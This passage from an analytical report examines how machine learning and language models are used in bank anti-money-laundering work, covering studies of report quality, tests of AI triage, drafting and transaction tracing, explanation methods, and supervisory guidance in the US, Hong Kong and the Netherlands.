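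Even if the 5 percent figure were exact, it would not show how many of the other 95 percent of reports were defensive. Banks must report suspicions without waiting for proof, so honest investigators will often turn out to be wrong. Some weak reports also become useful in combination. FinCEN says that the 37 successful prosecutions nominated for its 2025 awards drew on 16,172 bank reports, an average of 437 each. Investigators pick their best cases for awards, and many of those reports must have been routine cash reports, but an investigator could not have known in advance which ones would matter. In *Anti-Money Laundering*, Judge and Kashyap (2024) describe the system as expensive and far from effective, but they concede that its effectiveness is hard to measure.

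Britain provides a small test of what happens when banks file fewer minor reports. A bank that suspects it is handling criminal money can ask the National Crime Agency for a defence against money laundering, which protects it from prosecution if it goes ahead with the payment. In 2023 the government raised the value below which banks need not ask. According to the agency's *SARs Annual Report 2024*, requests then fell with no marked effect on the amount of money kept from criminals, while the number it refused rose. The agency had no comparison group, and small sums were unlikely to add much to the total, but the result suggests that the police lost little of value when banks stopped asking about them.

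### Evidence from Italian inspections

Takáts tested the theory against American data. Total fines and restitution in laundering cases rose about sixfold between 1996 and 2001, and reports multiplied, but prosecutions for money laundering peaked in 1999 and then declined. FinCEN complained in 2005 that banks were filing more and more reports "regardless of whether the conduct or transaction identified is suspicious". The pattern fits the theory, but the data cover one country over a few years. The prosecution count also includes only cases where laundering was the most serious offence, so it leaves out any drug or fraud case that a bank report helped to solve.

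Gara, Manaresi and colleagues (2019) provide a stronger test in *The impact of anti-money laundering oversight on banks' suspicious transaction reporting*, and its result fits the theory poorly. They studied 736 Italian banks in 2012 and 2013, 325 of which the authorities inspected. They measured how each inspected bank's reporting changed from the quarter before the inspection to the quarter after. They then subtracted the change over the same quarters at uninspected banks, giving more weight to those similar to the inspected bank in size, region and past reporting.

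Inspections raised the number of reports by about 18 percent, or 3.6 reports a quarter at an average bank. The effect came almost entirely from inspections that led to disciplinary action, which could be just a letter of reprimand. So fear of the supervisor makes banks report more, as Takáts assumed.

The Italian intelligence unit rates every report for risk, with software and then with its own analysts. Of the additional reports, about 1.6 a quarter got low ratings and 1.7 got high ones, nearly the same even split as before. If the banks had been reporting needlessly, most of the additional reports would have got low ratings. The estimated share of high ratings rose by 3 percentage points, which could easily be chance. The results are compatible with anything from a fall of about 2 points to a rise of about 9, so a large drop in the quality of reports is unlikely.

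Italian banks also grade the risk of each report before sending it. After an inspection, the share they marked as high risk rose by 7 percentage points, but the intelligence unit saw no clear increase in serious cases. Gara and colleagues suggest that the banks either sincerely believed they were finding more serious cases or wanted to look as if they were. If the second explanation is right, the banks inflated their ratings even though their reports were as good as before. This matters for Takáts's theory because an intelligence unit could use the grades to sort a large number of reports, but that would stop working if frightened banks marked everything as high risk.

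A later version of the study, *Anti-money-laundering oversight and banks' reporting of suspicious transactions* (Gara, Manaresi and colleagues, 2024), added data on what investigators did with the reports. It found that the increase included reports relevant to investigators, and some evidence that inspected banks became better at picking out suspicious customers. All four researchers worked at the Bank of Italy or its intelligence unit, so they were evaluating their own institutions. *Type I, Type II Errors and Deterrence in Anti-Money Laundering* (dalla Pellegrina, Di Maio and colleagues, 2022) is less encouraging. It found that Italy faced a trade-off between accurate reporting and deterring criminals after it moved to a risk-based approach, and that deterrence seemed to come first.

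The inspection study does not refute Takáts, who predicts harm only from excessive fines, because a reprimand to a small Italian bank is far milder than a billion-dollar American penalty. The study also doesn't settle what cheaper drafting would do. An inspection raises the risk a bank runs by not reporting, $p$ in the illustration, and a bank that responds by looking harder at its customers may find more real laundering. Drafting software lowers the cost of filing, $c$, but gives the bank no reason to look harder. The additional reports would come from alerts that analysts had already judged too weak to write up, so they could well be worse than the reports that followed inspections.

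### What software has changed so far

Official statistics are poorly suited to detecting this effect. FinCEN breaks down its totals by type of institution and type of suspected activity, and the National Crime Agency by sector and month. Neither breakdown shows which reports a machine-learning model helped to find or a language model helped to write.

A few large firms can also move the national total by themselves. According to FinCEN's *Year in Review for FY 2024* (2025), the ten largest filers sent about 45 percent of American reports. If one of average size among those ten doubled its filings after buying a drafting tool, the national total would rise by 4.5 percent, more than it has grown in an average year since 2022. A wave of fraud against that bank's customers could produce the same rise, so the total alone would not show the cause. The share of reviewed alerts that become reports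 would be more informative, particularly if a bank gave the tool to some teams before others and an intelligence unit rated the reports from both groups without knowing which had used it.

Britain has made reports easier to submit. Almost all of them now go through a new portal that accepts bulk submissions directly from a bank's software, and the number of reports did not rise in the year to March 2025. But submitting a report is only a small part of the work, and the old system also accepted reports in bulk.

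Intelligence units have complained about automated compliance software in general, though not specifically about language models. Italy's unit criticised the quality of the reports it received, saying in an annual report that even the largest institutions had relied too much on new and untested compliance systems, and that their reports had become less complete and harder to understand as a result. Fluent drafts from language models could make this problem harder to notice, because a weak suspicion would read as well as a strong one.

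European units are also short of people to read the reports they receive. EUROCROWD's *AMLA Report Reveals Fragmentation and Risks in EU's Fight Against Financial Crime* describes them as struggling with rising numbers of reports and limited expertise. In July 2026 AMLA began consulting on common report templates for the European Union. Standard fields would make it easier for an intelligence unit to sort reports by computer, which would reduce the harm from each needless report. They would also make it easier for a bank's software to fill in the form.

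## How accurate language models are at triage and report writing

In published tests, language models get amounts and dates mostly right when drafting reports, especially when other software checks their work. They do much worse at deciding whether an alert needs further investigation. Most of the tests are small, few use real bank cases, and some come from companies with a commercial interest in the results.

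### From a case file to a draft

The narrative, which explains what happened and why it looks suspicious, is the hardest part of a suspicious activity report to write. *With Precautions, AI Can Help With Suspicious Activity Filings* (Rimon, Shabana and Seelig, 2024) reports that examiners fault banks for narratives that don't fully cover who, what, when, where and why, and for leaving out connected people. FinCEN estimates that the final stages of preparing a report take 25 to 315 minutes. *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025) cites that estimate as a reason to let software write the first draft, and describes a system that does so.

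In the case of the student money mule, the system would first collect the alert, the payment records and the student's details, and turn them into structured summaries. Another program would then mask names and other confidential details, because the language model may run on an outside company's computers. The system would restore the real details when assembling the draft so that the investigator could check them.

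Classifiers built from decision trees, like those banks use for detection, estimate which crimes the case resembles. A planning program uses the estimates to choose among seven specialist checks. In the student's case, one check might examine how quickly money passed through the account, and another might examine the risk of the country it went to. The system can also search news reports and sanctions lists.

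A language model combines these findings into a narrative. A checking program compares the amounts, dates, countries and identities in the draft with the original data, and looks for disagreements with the specialist checks. It flags any mismatch to the investigator, who edits the draft before anyone files it. The system uses the edits to improve later drafts.

The automated check can miss errors because it relies on some of the same material as the draft. If the specialist check on countries wrongly treats the destination as high-risk, the language model will repeat the mistake and the checking program will not flag it, because the draft matches the specialist check.

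Naik and colleagues chose this elaborate design after a simpler one failed. They had given case files directly to language models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. The models wrote coherent drafts for simple cases, but when a case had several suspects or a long payment history, they invented interactions and transactions, even when told not to add anything. Correcting the drafts took as much time as the software had saved. GPT-4 and Claude 3 are now several generations old, so these failures are weak evidence of how current models would perform.

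### How people rated the drafts

Six investigators from a global financial technology company scored the system's drafts from 1 to 5. The drafts averaged 3.52 for completeness and 3.06 for efficiency, meaning how much time a draft would save. Naik and colleagues restate these scores as percentages, saying the drafts are 70 percent complete and save investigators around 61 percent of their time.

The 61 percent is the investigators' score of 3.06 divided by 5. Nobody timed the investigators, and no comparison group wrote the same reports unaided. By this method, a draft that every investigator gave the lowest possible score would still count as saving 20 percent of their time. The score is almost exactly the middle of the scale, so the investigators seem to have found the drafts moderately helpful.

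The same conversion makes other results look stronger than they are. The check for unusual locations scored 5 out of 5, which Naik and colleagues describe as "perfect accuracy", although the score is the investigators' opinion rather than a count of correct and incorrect flags. They also used a language model to compare drafts with narratives written by investigators. That could be a more useful test, but they report only that the scores were consistently high.

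OCBC's test of its language model was also small, but better controlled. Feature attribution identifies the ten inputs that most affected a customer's score in the bank's detection model, and a language model turns them into a short explanation for the analyst. Zhang and colleagues compared three open-weight models, which a bank can run on its own computers without sending customer data elsewhere. Each model explained the same 20 alerts, all on confirmed money mules, and evaluators scored the explanations from 1 to 5 without knowing which model had written them.

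| | GPT-OSS-120B | Qwen3-Next-80B | Gemma-3-27B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Factual accuracy | 4.20 | 3.65 | 2.55 |
| Fits a known mule pattern | 3.50 | 3.35 | 2.75 |
| Completeness | 2.90 | 3.30 | 2.80 |
| Usable without rewording | 3.35 | 3.35 | 2.60 |
| Seconds per alert | 5.7 | 20.2 | 40.4 |

OCBC chose GPT-OSS-120B, which was the most accurate and the fastest. But it found fewer warning signs per customer (2.80) than Qwen (3.35) and scored lower on completeness. The test used only 20 alerts, so small differences in the table could be chance, but the gap in factual accuracy between the best and worst models is too large to be chance.

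All three models most often made mistakes by exaggerating attribution values, sometimes by a factor of ten, and by misreading the ratio of incoming to outgoing money. An exaggerated attribution value overstates how much a fact mattered to the detection model. A misread ratio is worse because it can mislead the analyst about what the customer did.

One of the paper's two sample explanations may contain a different mistake. The model writes that "the entity has been around for a considerable time (over 32 years)" and raises the suspicion that somebody is misusing established accounts. The 32 years could be the customer's age, which is the detection model's most influential input, rather than the length of their relationship with the bank. An analyst could check this in the customer's file, but nothing in the explanation points to the possible error.

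The test also could not show how the models describe honest customers, because all 20 customers were mules. OCBC's prompt asks for suspicious patterns that explain the score, so the explanation will tend to support the alert. The other sample describes a customer who received money from 97 people or firms in 180 days and sent money to nine countries. The analyst confirmed that this customer was a mule, but the explanation does not mention that a small online shop with foreign suppliers might look much the same.

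### Errors that records can settle

Software can check some of a draft's claims against the bank's records. For example, it can add up the student's incoming payments to check a stated total of £9,000. But the records cannot show whether the student knew the money was stolen.

*From Tokens to Semantics* (2026) lists ten kinds of error in AI summaries of financial texts. Several are easy to check against a source, including wrong numbers, confused dates and facts attributed to the wrong person. Others need judgment, such as an invented cause, an unsupported inference or an overgeneralisation. The list defines an error as a claim that the source contradicts or fails to support, so it does not cover draft reports that can mislead even though every sentence in them is true.

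Another student might collect £9,000 from eleven friends and send it abroad to rent a holiday villa. The draft report could state the amounts, dates and destination correctly but leave out the message in which the student explained the booking to the bank. A program that checks each sentence against the records would miss the omission, so somebody has to read the file and recognise that the message matters.

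Tools for reducing the checkable errors seem to work. *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes a system that gathers evidence on each alert before passing it to a language model: the rule that fired, the customer's details, the relevant payments, similar past cases and the bank's policies. The model recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating the alert, and must cite evidence for each important claim. Other software then checks that the cited items exist and that the amounts and dates match, and sends any errors back for correction.

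A counterfactual check tests whether the model's stated reasons are its real ones. If the model recommends escalating a student's case because of a transfer abroad, the software removes that transfer and runs the model again. If the model makes the same recommendation and still cites the missing transfer, its recommendation did not depend on the transfer.

| | Language model alone | With retrieved evidence | With evidence and counterfactual checks |
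|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in numbers or dates | 11% | 6% | 3% |
| Invented policies | 14% | 5% | 2% |
| Citations that refer to real items | 62% | 96% | 98% |
| Sentences that their cited evidence supports | 54% | 83% | 88% |
| Reasoning changes properly when key evidence goes | 39% | 57% | 76% |

The comparison with the model working alone overstates the system's advantage. That model received only a summary of the alert and some payments, so it is not surprising that it invented policies it had never seen. Comparing the last two columns is fairer and shows smaller improvements. About one time in eight, even the full system cited evidence that did not support the sentence, and about one time in four it failed the test of its reasons.

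All of these tests used artificial alerts, mainly the set modelled on Spar Nord's, with policies and case notes that Torres and colleagues produced themselves. They do not name the language models. They also planned to measure unsupported assertions, meaning sentences that introduce facts found in none of the cited evidence, but published results only for errors in numbers and policies. The rate of unsupported assertions would have been the best guide to how often a draft adds plausible claims that aren't in the file.

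*Auditing fraud-specific edge features in graph attention models for interbank fraud surveillance* (2026) proposes a stricter rule for drafts, under which the language model could call a payment suspicious only if the detection model had given that payment enough weight in its score. This would prevent accusations with no basis in the score, but it would also carry the detection model's mistakes into the report. If the detection model had flagged an honest foreign student mainly because of payments from home, the draft could call those payments suspicious without mentioning that they were for tuition.

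Banks can also use language models to judge the drafts of other language models. *Rethinking LLMOps for Fraud and AML* (Naik, Dintakurthi and Wang, 2026) describes tests that a new model must pass before a bank uses it. Simple programs first check that the output has the right format, all the required fields and some citations. Several language models then score it against criteria that investigators have written, and a person decides when the scores disagree. This may catch some errors of judgment, if the judging models do not share the weaknesses of the model they assess. The published results mostly measure speed, which rose from about 630 requests an hour to 3,600, and do not show how often the judging models agree with experienced investigators.

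### Closing or escalating an alert

A well-written draft is of little use if the alert should have been closed. Torres and colleagues found that a language model alone was worse than gradient-boosted trees at picking which alerts to escalate, with an F1 score of 41 against 51. Adding retrieved evidence raised the language model's score to 59, and adding counterfactual checks raised it to 62, compared with 56 for a network model. With both additions, 53 percent of the alerts it escalated were suspicious. It caught 75 percent of the suspicious alerts, so a bank that let it close the alerts it didn't escalate would miss the other quarter.

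The newest test, from December 2026, covers an analyst's first review of an alert. Randall (2026), in *Can AI spot AML red flags?*, reports that Bretton AI, which sells AI-run compliance work to banks, gave 79 cases to 14 leading models. A model passed a case only if it made the right decision about escalation and wrote an accurate record that the bank could defend. Google's Gemini 4 Argon passed the most cases, 43 percent, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 40, Claude Opus 5.5 with 37, GPT-6 Astra with 34 and GPT-6.1 Sol with 33. The ranking is not very reliable, because only about eight cases separate first and fifth place.

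Across all the models, 65 percent of attempts reached the same decision as the human analysts, but only 28 percent also produced an adequate record and so passed. The average pass rate fell to 13 percent for cases with ten or more counterparties, and in 24 of the 79 cases no model passed.

For 11 of the 14 models, at least 70 percent of the wrong decisions were errors of judgment rather than errors about the data. The models often identified the warning signs but still reached the wrong conclusion, so an automatic check on amounts and dates would not have corrected these decisions. Eight of the models missed cases that needed escalation more often than they escalated harmless ones. Missed cases are the more dangerous mistake for a bank that uses the models to close alerts.

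Matching an analyst's decision does not prove that the decision was right. The 65 percent figure also does not apply to a real bank's queue. At the 2017 ratio of one report for every 25 alerts, closing every alert unread would match the final outcome 96 percent of the time, so the test presumably contains a much larger share of difficult or suspicious cases. Bretton also has an interest in showing that a general-purpose model is not enough by itself, since it sells a service built around such models. Randall gives no score for that service.

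An earlier test gave similar results. *Best LLMs gets 1 in 3 financial crime risk ratings wrong* (O'Donoghue, 2026) describes how Cove Labs, a firm that evaluates AI models, tested models from four leading developers on 110 fraud scenarios written by experts. The models had to identify possible financial crime and recommend what to do next, and even the best gave the wrong risk rating about one time in three. The scenarios were invented and covered only fraud. Laundering cases might be harder, since they seldom come with a victim's complaint.

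### Following the money

An investigator who takes over an escalated alert must trace where the money came from and where it went. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether an AI agent, a language model that can run searches and choose its next step, could do this on the Ethereum cryptocurrency network. The test used 24 real incidents from 2018 to 2025 and about 5 million transfers, most of them unrelated to the crimes.

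For each incident, the agent started with a few transfers already known to be involved. It could look up an account's payments, search by currency or date, and retrieve likely links where someone had swapped one currency for another or split a sum. It had up to 50 rounds to choose which accounts to follow, and then submitted a list of the transfers it classified as part of the laundering. Fu and colleagues compared the list with the transfers earlier researchers had linked to the incident.

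GPT-6 Astra ran once on each of the 24 incidents. On average, 81 percent of the transfers it submitted were correct, and it found 60 percent of the transfers it should have, though in a typical incident nearly everything it submitted was correct. In 23 incidents, it also reached accounts that the starting clues had not mentioned.

The averages count every incident equally, whatever its size, and the agent did badly on the three largest, which were the thefts from the exchanges Bybit and Upbit and the PlusToken fraud. In each, at least 85 percent of the transfers it submitted were correct, but it found less than 2 percent of the laundering transfers. In the Upbit case, it submitted 1,800 transfers when there were 431,719 to find. Across all incidents, it found about 12,000 of roughly 690,000 laundering transfers, or less than 2 percent.

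Nobody would expect an investigator to list 400,000 transfers one at a time either, and a sensible one would write a program to trace the money. It is more worrying that the agent stopped after seeing less than 2.5 percent of the relevant transfers, because a report based on its work could be accurate in every detail and still miss nearly all of the crime.

The agent made other mistakes on smaller incidents. In the BadgerDAO case, its searches returned all 189 laundering transfers, but it submitted only six, and the only correct one was the clue it had started with. In the Bitpoint case, it submitted 648 transfers, of which only 49 were right, so it would have implicated many unrelated payments.

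Some of the apparent misses may have been good decisions. In one incident, the agent left out 193 transfers it had seen, but 192 of them had moved no money. Excluding those 192 transfers, its recall for that incident would have been over 99 percent instead of 64 percent.

Fu and colleagues also ran four models three times each on the Bybit case. At least 87 percent of what each model submitted was correct, but GPT-6 Astra kept 52 percent of the relevant transfers it had seen, while three versions of the older GPT-5.6 kept less than 5 percent. The models differed more in how they used their search results than in what they found. This suggests that models are quickly getting better at assembling long cases, though three runs per model on one incident are limited evidence.

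Ethereum's records are public, so the agent could follow money through any account, whereas a bank's investigator cannot follow it once it reaches another bank. The agent was also told that a crime had taken place and which transfers to start from, so it did not have to decide whether a customer was suspicious, which is where the models in Bretton's test most often went wrong.

### Claims from banks and vendors

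Some banks already use AI agents on live alerts. FNBO, a bank in Omaha, says agents halve the time it takes to research alerts for fraud, sanctions and money laundering (Crosman, 2026, *How FNBO uses agentic AI to investigate financial crime*). That doesn't show whether the bank reaches the right conclusion as often as before.

Vendors quote accuracy figures mainly for name screening, in which a bank compares its customers and payments with lists of sanctioned or otherwise risky people. SymphonyAI says that in a trial on sanctions alerts, its agents agreed with investigators in over 98 percent of cases. But the Bank Policy Institute's survey found so few true matches that, at a typical large American bank, software that closed every alert unread would have agreed with investigators more often than SymphonyAI's agents did. The important question is whether the remaining cases were harmless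 alerts that the agents passed to a person or true matches that they closed.

causaLens' *98% to 1%* describes a financial firm that received about 105,000 screening alerts a month, of which 95 to 98 percent were false. The vendor claims that in a pilot its software missed no true cases and had a false positive rate of 1 percent. The two percentages in the title probably do not measure the same thing. The 98 percent is the share of alerts that were false, and the 1 percent is more likely to be the share of false alerts that the software failed to close.

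How much weight the claim that the software missed nothing deserves depends on how many true cases the pilot contained. If there were 20, the software could plausibly have caught them all even if it would miss up to about 14 percent of true cases in the long run. By the firm's figures, between 2,100 and 5,250 alerts a month were not false. Missing 1 percent of those would mean 21 to 52 missed cases a month.

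Bretton offers to take over alert reviews that banks now send to outsourcing firms. In *AI-native managed services for AML*, it promises half the price per case and quality control on every case, and says that a typical outsourcer checks only 5 to 15 percent. Bretton AI (2026) had described its agents as suited to repetitive first reviews, and said that complex escalated cases need an experienced investigator's judgment. No general-purpose model passed half of the first reviews in Bretton's own benchmark, which suggests that even these are difficult, though the company's agents may do better than the models they are built on.

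Checking every case is better than checking one in ten, if the checks are as good. At half the price, people can hardly be repeating each review in full, so much of the checking is presumably automatic. Automatic checks should catch a wrong amount or an empty field, but they are less likely to catch cases where an agent listed all the right warning signs and closed the alert anyway.

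## What banks must be able to explain to supervisors

An examiner may review one of the software's decisions a year or more later. Suppose the police have since arrested the student money mule, whom the bank's model flagged, and the laundering car dealer, whom it never flagged. The examiner could ask why the system picked out the student, why it passed over the dealer, and why the bank thinks the system as a whole suits its risks. Banks have reasonable tools for explaining the student's score. The dealer's score is harder to explain, and a bank cannot use explanations of individual scores to show that the whole system suits its risks.

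In *Managing explanations*, published by the Bank for International Settlements, Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues (2025) distinguish between local explanations, which cover one result, and global ones, which describe how a model behaves in general. They expect customers to care more about local explanations and regulators more about global ones. Examiners of anti-money-laundering programmes need both, because they review individual customer files as well as the system.

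### Dividing a score among three facts

The usual tool for a local explanation is feature attribution, which divides a model's score among the inputs that produced it. SHAP, the best-known method, uses an idea from game theory for sharing a team's winnings fairly among its players. The software estimates the model's average score when only some of the facts about a customer are fixed, filling in the rest with other customers' values.

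Suppose a model scores customers from 0 to 100 using only three inputs, and the student's account is new, has many new payers and has just sent most of its money abroad. These scores are invented:

| Facts the model knows | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 2 |
| New account | 5 |
| Many new payers | 11 |
| Money sent abroad | 8 |
| New account, many new payers | 21 |
| New account, money sent abroad | 16 |
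| Many new payers, money sent abroad | 50 |
| All three | 80 |

The student scores 80, which is 78 points above the average customer. The new account's share of those points depends on when the model learns about it. If the model learns it first, the score rises from 2 to 5, a gain of 3 points. If the model learns it last, the score rises from 50 to 80, a gain of 30. SHAP averages the gain over all six possible orders, which gives 14 points to the new account, 34 to the new payers and 30 to the transfer abroad:

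$$80 = 2 + 14 + 34 + 30$$

This is a good explanation of why the system flagged the student. The examiner can check the payers and the transfer against the bank's records and judge whether they deserved attention.

But the three numbers don't show that the combination mattered most. New payers alone add 9 points and a transfer abroad alone adds 6, but together they add 48. The split also depends on whom the software compares the student with. If it used other students instead of all customers, the new account might count for almost nothing, because many students have one. Both splits would be correct, so the bank needs to record which comparison it used. In a model like OCBC's, which measures payments over four periods, the influence of a single burst of payments can also be spread over several inputs, none of which looks important.

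### The customer the model passed over

SHAP can also break down a low score. It might show that the car dealer scored 4 because he had held his account for twelve years and his deposits were steady. But the bank did not know that his file needed explaining until the police arrested him. SHAP also covers only the model's inputs. If the warning sign was that the dealership hardly sold any cars, and no input measures sales, the explanation will not include it.

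A counterfactual explanation, which identifies the smallest change that would have produced a different result, may help the examiner more. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues give the example of a loan applicant who learns that an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 would have secured the loan. In the dealer's case, the bank might find that its model would have flagged him if he had sent the money abroad within two days. That would suggest that the model relies on fast transfers and misses launderers who wait. Such explanations would also be useful to launderers, so a bank could give them to its supervisor but hardly to its customers.

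Sometimes limited staffing, more than the model, explains why a bank did not review a customer. OCBC's analysts review about 100 cases a week, so they would not see a customer ranked below those, even one with a high score. U.S. Bank capped the number of alerts to suit the number of investigators. An examiner who asks only about the score may not learn that staffing decided the outcome.

Averaging attributions over thousands of customers shows which inputs matter most to the model overall. It might show, for example, that the model relies heavily on age or makes little use of cash deposits. But it doesn't show whether the model can catch a particular kind of laundering. A bank with many importers among its customers needs to know whether its system detects false invoices, and it can only find out by testing the system on such cases or looking for them among the customers the system did not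 flag.

### How faithful the explanations are

An explanation can also be wrong about the model. In *Explainable and Trustworthy AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, Shahbazi, Sasani and colleagues (2026) tested explanations on the artificial IBM payments, in which the laundering schemes are known in full. They trained a network model and took five laundering payments from each type of scheme. For each payment, a program called GNNExplainer searched for the surrounding payments that most affected the model's prediction. The researchers then compared its choices with the scheme's other payments.

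The overlap is the number of payments on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two lists of ten payments each, with five in common, have an overlap of 33 percent.

| Type of scheme | Share of the scheme within the model's view | Overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Random, with no fixed shape | 54% | 48.0% |
| Fan-in: many accounts pay one | 100% | 34.8% |
| Scatter-gather: one pays many, which pay one | 100% | 19.7% |
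| Cycle: the money returns to its start | 88% | 18.3% |
| Fan-out: one account pays many | 100% | 16.7% |
| Gather-scatter: many pay one, which pays many | 100% | 8.1% |
| Stack: several layers of accounts | 24% | 4.1% |

The payments that the explanations pointed to had an average overlap of 21.4 percent with the scheme, compared with 1.0 percent for payments chosen at random, so the explanations did contain information. But many of the payments they pointed to were not part of the scheme. About half were part of it for fan-in schemes, and only about one in 27 for stacks.

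Shahbazi and colleagues attribute the poor result for stacks largely to the model using only payments within a few steps of the one it is scoring. On average, only 24 percent of a stack lay within that range. This cannot be the whole reason, because their method scores each explanation only against the part of the scheme within range, and the explanations included only about 4 percent of that part, or roughly 1 percent of the whole scheme. Shahbazi and colleagues also left out an eighth type of scheme because none of its payments were within range. Counting it as zero would lower the average overlap to 18.7 percent.

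A low overlap could mean that GNNExplainer misdescribed the model. It could also mean that the model flagged a payment because of its amount or currency, without using the rest of the scheme, and that GNNExplainer reported this correctly. The test cannot tell these cases apart. Either would concern an examiner, the second because a model that is right for the wrong reasons may fail on real customers. With only five payments of each type, the differences between types are also uncertain.

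These results are for network models. Decision trees are easier to explain because software can follow every branch and calculate SHAP values exactly. The main risk with tree models, which most banks use, is therefore that people or other software misread the values, as OCBC's language model sometimes did.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues list other weaknesses of these methods. A small change in the data can produce a very different explanation, a misleading explanation can look plausible, and there is no generally accepted measure of whether an explanation is correct or complete. They also cite research suggesting that people can follow only about seven rules at once. An explanation of a model with 280 inputs would therefore either be too long to follow or leave out most of the inputs.

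Some researchers propose giving examiners and analysts a measure of the model's confidence as well. Shahbazi and colleagues used a method called conformal prediction, which sets separate cut-offs for laundering and ordinary payments so that about 90 percent of each group gets the right label. Payments that could belong to either group go to a person. At this setting, the method confidently labelled 14.56 percent of the test payments, or about 180,000, as laundering. Only about 2,000 were, so roughly 99 percent of those labels were wrong. The method met its 90 percent target, but an examiner who heard "90 percent coverage" could easily think that nine out of ten flagged payments were criminal.

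### What supervisors ask for

In the United States, the main document is *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), which the Federal Reserve and two other banking regulators issued jointly on April 17. It replaced general guidance from 2011 and a 2021 statement on anti-money-laundering models. The 2021 statement mostly reassured banks. According to the law firm Schulte Roth & Zabel, it reminded them that the 2011 guidance was not binding and that they did not have to duplicate their independent testing.

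The new guidance is not binding either. Regulators will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it, but they can still act if poor control of a model leads to unsafe practices or a breach of the law. They expect it to matter most to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

The guidance describes model validation as an independent check on a model and its limits. Validators first examine whether the design, assumptions and data make sense. If the theory behind a model is hard to assess, they can use interpretability measures or compare the model with others. They then compare its results with actual outcomes, and the bank keeps monitoring the model as its customers and products change. Explanations of scores are therefore one of several kinds of evidence, and a bank can sometimes use a comparison with other models instead.

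Banks normally validate a model before they first use it. In urgent cases, the regulators accept that a bank may start earlier, provided it takes account of the model's limits and adds controls. The Wolfsberg Group takes a similar position. But the regulators say that models built to help meet regulatory requirements are generally riskier than others. Transaction monitoring is a regulatory requirement, so a bank could find it hard to argue that its monitoring model needs only a light check.

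The guidance excludes simple fixed rules, unless their design or use rests on statistical, economic or financial theory. It also excludes generative and agentic AI, because the regulators consider them new and fast-changing. If a bank's monitoring software uses crude rules to raise alerts, a classifier to rank them and a language model to write them up, the guidance would therefore cover only the classifier. The regulators expect banks to decide for themselves which controls suit the excluded tools.

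An opinion article in American Banker complains that this leaves bankers to sort out the hardest questions alone. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), one of the three regulators, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that it plans to ask the industry about its use of AI, including generative and agentic systems. In July this was still only a plan, according to the consultancy CRA's *Model Risk Management Guidance SR 26-2 in the Era of AI* (2026).

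Hong Kong's supervisor has gone further in promoting AI. In *Use of Artificial Intelligence for Monitoring of Suspicious Activities*, a circular sent to banks in September 2024, the HKMA said that AI monitoring had proved more effective and efficient than the usual rules. Banks with significant operations in Hong Kong had to study whether they could adopt it, draw up a plan, and submit both with board approval by the end of March 2025. A bank that wants to keep its rules may therefore have to explain why, whereas banks usually have to justify switching to AI.

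HKMA set out its reasons in an annex, *What are the benefits of artificial intelligence in monitoring suspicious activities?* (2024). One is that banks using AI turned a larger share of their alerts into reports without making their systems less effective. HKMA gives no figures for this and does not indicate how the banks measured the laundering they missed.

Its examiners still look closely at how the systems work. Earlier that year, HKMA's *Thematic Review of Transaction Monitoring Systems and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) covered system-wide matters: who oversees monitoring systems, the quality of their data, the scenarios they look for, how banks set thresholds and how often they review them. According to *HKMA Supporting Artificial Intelligence Adoption in AML/CFT* (2025), a summary by the law firm Timothy Loh LLP, over 30 percent of institutions had adopted AI monitoring by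 November 2025, and HKMA expected the share to exceed 80 percent within two years.

Supervisors disagree about how well a bank must understand software it buys. American regulators accept that a vendor may keep its code and data secret, but still expect the bank to understand the model's design and check its performance. The law firm Tanner De Witt notes in *Technology Risks and Rewards from Process Automation and Artificial Intelligence* (2025) that banks in Hong Kong remain fully responsible for the results of a vendor's system. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues report that Japan allows banks to validate vendors' models with the best information available, while the United Arab Emirates considers a model unfit for use if the bank does not fully understand it. In a 2024 British survey that they cite, half of the firms reported only a partial understanding of the AI they used. If Britain strictly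 applied the Emirati standard, many of those firms would have to give up some of their tools.

Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also cite the Monetary Authority of Singapore's observation that no established methods exist for explaining generative AI output. Under Singapore's principles, firms should let customers question and appeal AI-driven decisions, and the EU's AI Act has similar provisions.

In Europe, the most detailed thinking on explanation concerns models that estimate credit losses and set a bank's capital. The European Banking Authority has suggested that banks avoid unnecessary complexity in these models. The rules also require the models' results to be "plausible and intuitive", but the Dutch central bank and its sister regulator pointed out that an AI model's result may seem odd and still turn out to be the better estimate. Similarly, an analyst monitoring for money laundering could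 dismiss a good alert because the reasons for it look strange. On money laundering, European supervisors have mostly stated principles. The officials from AMLA and Austria who wrote in Eurofi's magazine both want explainability, but neither specifies how much is enough.

### bunq against the Dutch central bank

A Dutch court case tested how far a supervisor can dictate a bank's methods. Dutch law requires banks to establish the purpose and intended nature of each customer relationship. The online bank bunq did this without asking every customer about it. Instead, it used AI and an analysis of its customer data to build a standard profile, which it assigned to each new customer. The law firm Allen & Overy's commentary, *Bunq decision leaves room for financial institutions to tailor Customer Due Diligence*, gives examples of the profile's limits: an age between 18 and 60, up to 150 payments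 a month and a balance of no more than €10,000. Most of bunq's customers fitted the profile.

The central bank, De Nederlandsche Bank (DNB, unrelated to the Norwegian bank with the same initials), objected that giving every customer the same profile did not count as investigating each one. In 2019 it ordered bunq to change its approach. According to the Dutch trade publication Computable, DNB wanted bunq to ask every new customer what the account was for. bunq replied that it could learn this in other ways, for example from data its app sent when somebody applied for an account. As the industry group Holland FinTech (2022) notes, the dispute also covered transaction monitoring, because a bank that doesn't know what an account is for cannot easily tell which payments are unusual.

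On October 18, 2022, the Trade and Industry Appeals Tribunal, the highest Dutch court for such cases, ruled that the law requires banks to establish the purpose of a customer relationship but does not prescribe how. It found that the central bank had not shown why bunq could get this information from business customers only by asking them, or that bunq's data analysis was inadequate for private customers. The tribunal also accepted that bunq could monitor payments based on the customer profile.

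bunq lost on other points. The tribunal agreed that it had failed to investigate where some customers' money came from and had not handled politically exposed persons properly. These are people in prominent public positions, who carry a higher risk of corruption. DNB's *Response to Tribunal ruling in bunq case* (2022) adds that bunq had also broken the rules on identifying the ultimate owners of its customers.

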